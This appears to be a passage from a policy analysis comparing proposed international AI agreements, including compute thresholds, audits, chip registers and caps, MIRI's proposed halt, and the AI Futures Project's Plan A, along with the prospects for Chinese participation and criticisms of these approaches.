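The draft also defines a FLOP as an operation on 32-bit numbers. Developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so a company could claim that its training run used hardly any FLOP. How much a limit restricts training therefore depends heavily on such definitions, though negotiators could fix this one in a sentence.

Because a violation could happen quickly, Miotti and Wasil would require each state to test regularly whether it can stop a training run before, or immediately after, the run crosses the threshold. For a run on a million chips, the state would have to act within about 42 minutes. Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, since they expect dangerous AI to need less computation over time. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues cite, think officials should revise such thresholds as often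 as every couple of months.

### Audits above a threshold

Under the treaty proposed by Scholefield and colleagues, developers could cross a threshold but would then have to submit their models, information security and management to audits. A network of national AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if they found the risk unacceptable.

Earlier proposals set very different compute thresholds for regulating AI training. Miotti and Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP, Tolga Bilge's draft treaty uses 10²³, a group led by Robert Trager suggests 10²⁴, and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵. One H100 would need about a month to reach the lowest of these and almost 800 years to reach the highest. Some proposals add further restrictions. Bilge's treaty, for example, would let only a joint international laboratory train models above 10²³ FLOP and would ban all training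 above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

An auditor can consider evidence about a particular model, so a harmless model need not be forbidden just because it is big, as it could be under a fixed numerical limit. But nobody knows how to test a model reliably. Small changes in the wording of a test can change the result considerably, and the UK's AI safety institute says its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

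It also matters whether a model must be proved dangerous or proved safe, and for a treaty between rivals this choice may matter more than the threshold. The researcher Luca Righetti notes that a model that fails a test of dangerous biology knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous, since answering questions is not the same as helping an amateur build a weapon. He wants tests so realistic that a bad result would convince any policymaker, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a bioweapon with AI. Miotti and Wasil would instead require developers to show "affirmative evidence of safety". If two governments disagreed about a model, Righetti's approach would let the run continue until someone proved the model dangerous, while Miotti and Wasil's would stop it until the developer proved the model safe.

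The network also has a more practical problem. As of early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed safety institutes or similar bodies in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada, but not in China. The Chinese government would be very unlikely to let a network without a Chinese member pause work at Chinese companies.

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, November 2026), Martin and Kelly also place the limits on the process of building and releasing AI, which makes their model a use limit. They argue that governments can constrain this process in ways that others can verify, report on and independently audit.

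### Limits on speed and conditions on imports

Aguirre's training limit of 10²⁷ FLOP is twice the compute used to train Grok 4, so it would not have stopped any known model. He also proposes a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running an AI, which covers inference, as a training limit does not. A system running at that maximum speed would take 116 days to reach the training limit.

The speed limit is high enough that reaching it would take about 250,000 H100s. A model with 100 billion weights could produce 500 million tokens a second without exceeding it, and a research agent that uses 10 million tokens a day runs at less than a four-millionth of it. An agreement would also have to define what counts as one AI. A company could run any number of copies of a model if each counted separately, whereas counting all copies together would make the limit work much like a cap on the chips that serve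 the model.

In Aguirre's example, the United States first asks every company that is based there, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop training runs above the limit. It also tells other countries that it may lift the pause if they don't follow. Licensing follows within about a year. The condition about American-made chips would need rewording, because TSMC makes most advanced chips in Taiwan. However, US export law already covers many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology.

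The Secure Chips Agreement would make chip imports conditional on accepting use limits. Each state would regulate its own developers, for example by approving large training runs in advance and requiring reports on how data centres are used. An International AI Agency would check these national rules, and a state could import advanced chips only if the agency had certified its rules.

This would put pressure on countries that import all their chips, but less on China, which makes some of its own, and almost none on the United States, whose companies design most of the world's supply. A certified state could also buy as many chips as it liked. The same paper suggests that the United States and its allies could train frontier models together in one large project. China would probably not see that as a mutual limit, because the agreement would restrict its chip supply while a rival alliance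 trained the strongest models.

### MIRI's agreement

Scher and colleagues would count chips far more thoroughly, but they too would do so to enforce limits on training, which they set at thresholds of 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. They would allow up to 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities, an amount of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. Each member would submit a register of its chip clusters within 120 days and update it every 90 days.

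Members would also have to track new chips as they leave the factories, because the register would go out of date between updates. At the 2026 pace, the industry sells about 10 million H100-equivalents every 90 days, half as many as it had sold in total by the end of 2025.

The thresholds are low because nobody knows at what scale models become dangerous. Scher and colleagues think that setting the limit too high could be catastrophic, while setting it too low would only mean giving up some useful AI. They also prefer stopping too early to waiting for a warning, because once a dangerous model existed, inspectors would need to control inference as well.

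Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades, so the limit of 16 chips has to account for more efficient training. The limit looks excessively strict at today's efficiency, since 16 H100s would take about a thousand years to repeat Grok 4's training run, even at 10¹⁵ useful operations a second per chip. If efficiency tripled every year despite the ban on research, those 16 chips could match Grok 4 with a one-year run after just over six years.

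Scher and colleagues reject the easier plan of monitoring only new chips. New chips will soon far outnumber old ones, but they argue that the danger depends on how many chips go unmonitored, not on their share of the total. Suppose a government had hidden 200,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 1% of all those sold by then. If the world's stock tripled in each of the next two years, the hidden chips would make up only about 0.1% of it, but they could still complete a training run the size of Grok 4's in 72 days.

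They also doubt that voluntary declarations would reassure anyone, since each side would assume the other was hiding chips. Police and intelligence services would therefore have to search for hidden chips. If Anyone Builds It's *Article V Chip Consolidation* suggests that chips may need to be gathered in a few places only at first, since inspectors might be able to monitor them without centralising them after a few years of work on chip security. Refitting existing chips could take one to two years if inspectors already knew where the chips were.

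The United States and China would govern the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powers. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the council can change the rules quickly. Both countries are needed because the nearest Chinese company might catch up only six months into an American pause. Even if both paused, the next developer in another country might catch up within a couple of years, so members would stop exporting chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They could move on to sanctions and eventually sabotage.

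The restrictions would end only when researchers had a years-long record of solving problems in AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their proposal doesn't exist. They suggest starting with measures that build confidence and transparency, and adding the burdensome restrictions later.

### Plan A

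The AI Futures Project would slow AI much less. In its scenario, AI keeps improving until about 2035, when it matches the best human experts at almost all tasks. Governments then pause further gains while researchers work on safety, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project calls this a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox, it gives something like this scenario a 5 to 20% chance.

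Under the chip rules Astral Codex Ten describes, factories, buyers and data centres would register with their governments and admit inspectors, and buyers would need permission to resell chips. Data centres that train models would publish the size of their training runs and prove that they run the code they claim to run.

Plan A limits computing at more than one level. The text that *Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review on the forum LessWrong, quotes from the scenario has the member countries cap their total production of chips and robots at fourfold growth a year. For 2032, it gives the United States a cap of 5 billion H100-equivalents. The passage doesn't make clear whether this is the country's whole stock or one year's output, but the difference is smaller than it sounds. When production quadruples every year, all the chips from earlier years add only a third to the latest year's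 output, so the total would be between 5 and 7 billion either way. (Rodriguez and Cox mention one doubling a year instead of fourfold growth, though they may mean the growth of the economy.)

According to Astral Codex Ten, every AI company would also work under the same limit on computing power, which the member countries would gradually raise. The AI Futures Project expects that by 2035 about ten companies, in three to six countries, will have at least a quarter as much computing power as the leader. The purpose is to prevent any one company or government from gaining a decisive advantage. In these accounts, regulators would ban particular methods as they came to consider them unsafe, rather than set a fixed FLOP threshold for training runs.

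The national cap slows an economy projected in the scenario to grow by more than 80% a year. Permits for chips and robots become so scarce that one robot permit costs about $200,000, and in 2032 every citizen receives a dividend of $45,000. The cap can't be meant to prevent large training runs, because with 5 billion H100-equivalents the United States could repeat Grok 4's run in about four minutes. That is more than 100 times the probable American stock at the end of 2026. If that stock continued to triple every year, it would not reach the cap until the spring of 2031.

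Limiting robots also protects the agreement, since a country with enough robots could quickly rebuild its chip factories if the deal broke down. According to the review on LessWrong, this cap would probably be the hardest part to negotiate, and there is no obvious way to divide the allowance between the United States and China. The review proposes leaving the cap out of the initial deal.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that Plan A would also use chip counts to limit private inference. Only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could serve consumers without anyone storing their conversations. Another 100 million could offer partial privacy, and 100 billion could offer none. The fully private chips would be one in a million of the total, and a little over a tenth of the number OpenAI probably used for inference at the end of 2025. An author of Plan A replied to this criticism that the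 plan would still work reasonably well with a much larger private share.

MIRI's proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would ban much of the research into more efficient AI algorithms, while Plan A would make companies publish it. The AI Futures Project thinks sharing algorithms would remove much of the incentive to race, because no company would have a secret lead to protect. But a covert project could also use the published methods, so which approach is safer depends on how many chips such a project could hide. The review on LessWrong supports openness if governments can suppress covert projects, but expresses growing doubt that they can.

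Phones and laptops are a possible source of hidden computing power. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that a developer would have to link 5 to 10% of these devices worldwide to train one frontier model, which nobody could do secretly. If production of consumer devices looked likely to roughly double from its present level, Plan A would require permits for their chips or a redesign that makes the chips useless for training AI.

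The researcher Tom Davidson raises the objection to Plan A that bears most on stock caps. He compares a growing stock of chips to dry tinder. If the agreement held for several years and then collapsed, governments would start racing with far more computing power than they have today, and AI might improve much faster than if they had never slowed down. A stock cap would reduce this danger. The LessWrong review replies that speed may matter less than how much researchers have learned about alignment by then, which they would have had extra years to study. Neither side has measurements to support its view, but Davidson's objection is serious for anyone who expects the deal to fail.

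### Persuading China

A cap on growth rates would preserve today's ranking. At the end of 2025, the United States had 14 million H100-equivalents and China had 2 million. If both stocks grew fourfold a year for three years, they would reach 896 million and 128 million. China would still have one-seventh of the US total, and the absolute gap would be 64 times as wide.

Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argue that China will not sign a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. In their view, the United States must be prepared to threaten to throttle China's progress to get an agreement that slows both countries. They call this bargain "Trade Throttling for Pacing" in their subtitle.

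China's dependence on foreign hardware gives Washington a way to do this. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that Chinese companies get two-fifths of their AI computing by renting chips through the cloud, and the American rule of November 2026 limits those rentals. But a threat is most useful before it is carried out. Now that the rule exists, Washington would have to offer to relax it, and Chinese companies would have to believe that the next administration wouldn't bring it back. Throttling also encourages China to build its own chip industry, which would eventually make the threat worthless.

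*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* doubts that China is worried enough to sign. It puts the American lead in AI models at perhaps eight months and says China leads in batteries, industrial robots, electricity and many other areas. A confident, rising power might not accept one of the most invasive agreements in history to avoid a defeat it doesn't expect. The Plan A author who replied conceded that this would undermine their argument for China's interest in a deal, but added that the country falling behind always has more reason to want one, so the United States would become keener if China caught up. That is plausible, but it also means that whichever country is ahead will be reluctant to sign.

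### The case against counting and capping

Some analysts reject the whole approach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, calls it a "category error" to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It describes AI as a general-purpose capability, and the contest over AI as one between industries for computing power, chip factories and talent. On this view, an AI chip is more like a machine tool than a missile, and a country that gives up chips weakens its economy and armed forces wherever they use AI.

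This argument is strong against stock caps but weaker against limits on training, because most of the proposals above would treat chips much as the chemical treaty treats phosgene, which industry may keep using. Something can also have a general purpose and still be countable. The institute's own list of what states compete for includes computing power and chip factories, and both are fairly easy to count.

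The institute also argues that China would gain from any slowdown, because China knows it is behind in foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks) and in the hardware to run them, and so benefits from slowing everyone else while it speeds up. A verified limit would slow China too, but the leader would give up more, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. They accept this loss because they believe a superintelligence built by anyone would threaten everyone, so being first would be no advantage. Someone who expects AI to remain a controllable tool has no reason to give up that lead. This disagreement about AI explains most of the disagreement about treaties, and better inspections would not settle it.

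A related worry is that China would sign and then cheat. Scher and colleagues don't ask the United States to trust China, and they assume that China won't trust the United States either. Each would have its own intelligence services search for hidden chips. Whether this is enough depends on how many chips they would miss. According to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), Plan A aims to track 98.5% of chips. If one government held the remaining 1.5% of the stock expected at the end of 2026, it would have 900,000 H100-equivalents and could repeat Grok 4's training run in 16 days. In practice, several countries and many smugglers would each hold some of the untracked chips, but even a tenth of those chips would be enough to repeat the run in less than six months.

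Alternatively, the United States could limit China's chip stock by itself, which would require no trust. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (2026) argues that export rules should be designed to keep America's total computing power ahead, whereas current rules are meant to keep China's chips a generation behind. This would be a kind of stock limit, but it would bind only China and leave the United States free to train whatever it liked.

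Other critics worry more about the inspections than about cheating, and say Plan A would create a surveillance state. Astral Codex Ten replies by comparing Plan A's chip rules to US controls on medicines such as Xanax, whose makers and sellers must also register and admit inspectors. It adds that the US export rules of January 2026 already require chipmakers to check their customers' identity and security, and that hardly anyone called those rules dystopian.

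The comparison works for a register of chips, but *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* raises a concern about how Plan A would verify chip use. Plan A would put taps on data-centre cables, through which governments could read what people ask AI systems and what the systems answer. If most business, engineering and politics came to depend on AI, these taps would expose nearly all of it. Governments might also keep the taps but break their privacy promises, since nothing in the agreement forces either side to honour them. Plan A's author accepts that this could happen, but argues that it could also happen under the other plans, and that having more AI companies in more countries would make abuse harder.

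According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for deciding what to prohibit. At one point in the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for AI to keep learning after release. Chinese regulators think the method is fine, but American regulators want to ban it. The two presidents argue and threaten each other by phone until China gives in. The AI Futures Project replies that it would welcome a better procedure, and that bargaining with full information would still be better than the present situation.

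That may be too optimistic, because each side could also disable the other's chips. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can show both sides that missiles are in the air. With AI, the warning would depend on the judgement of experts who often disagree, and a government might destroy its rival's data centres over a training method that later proved harmless.
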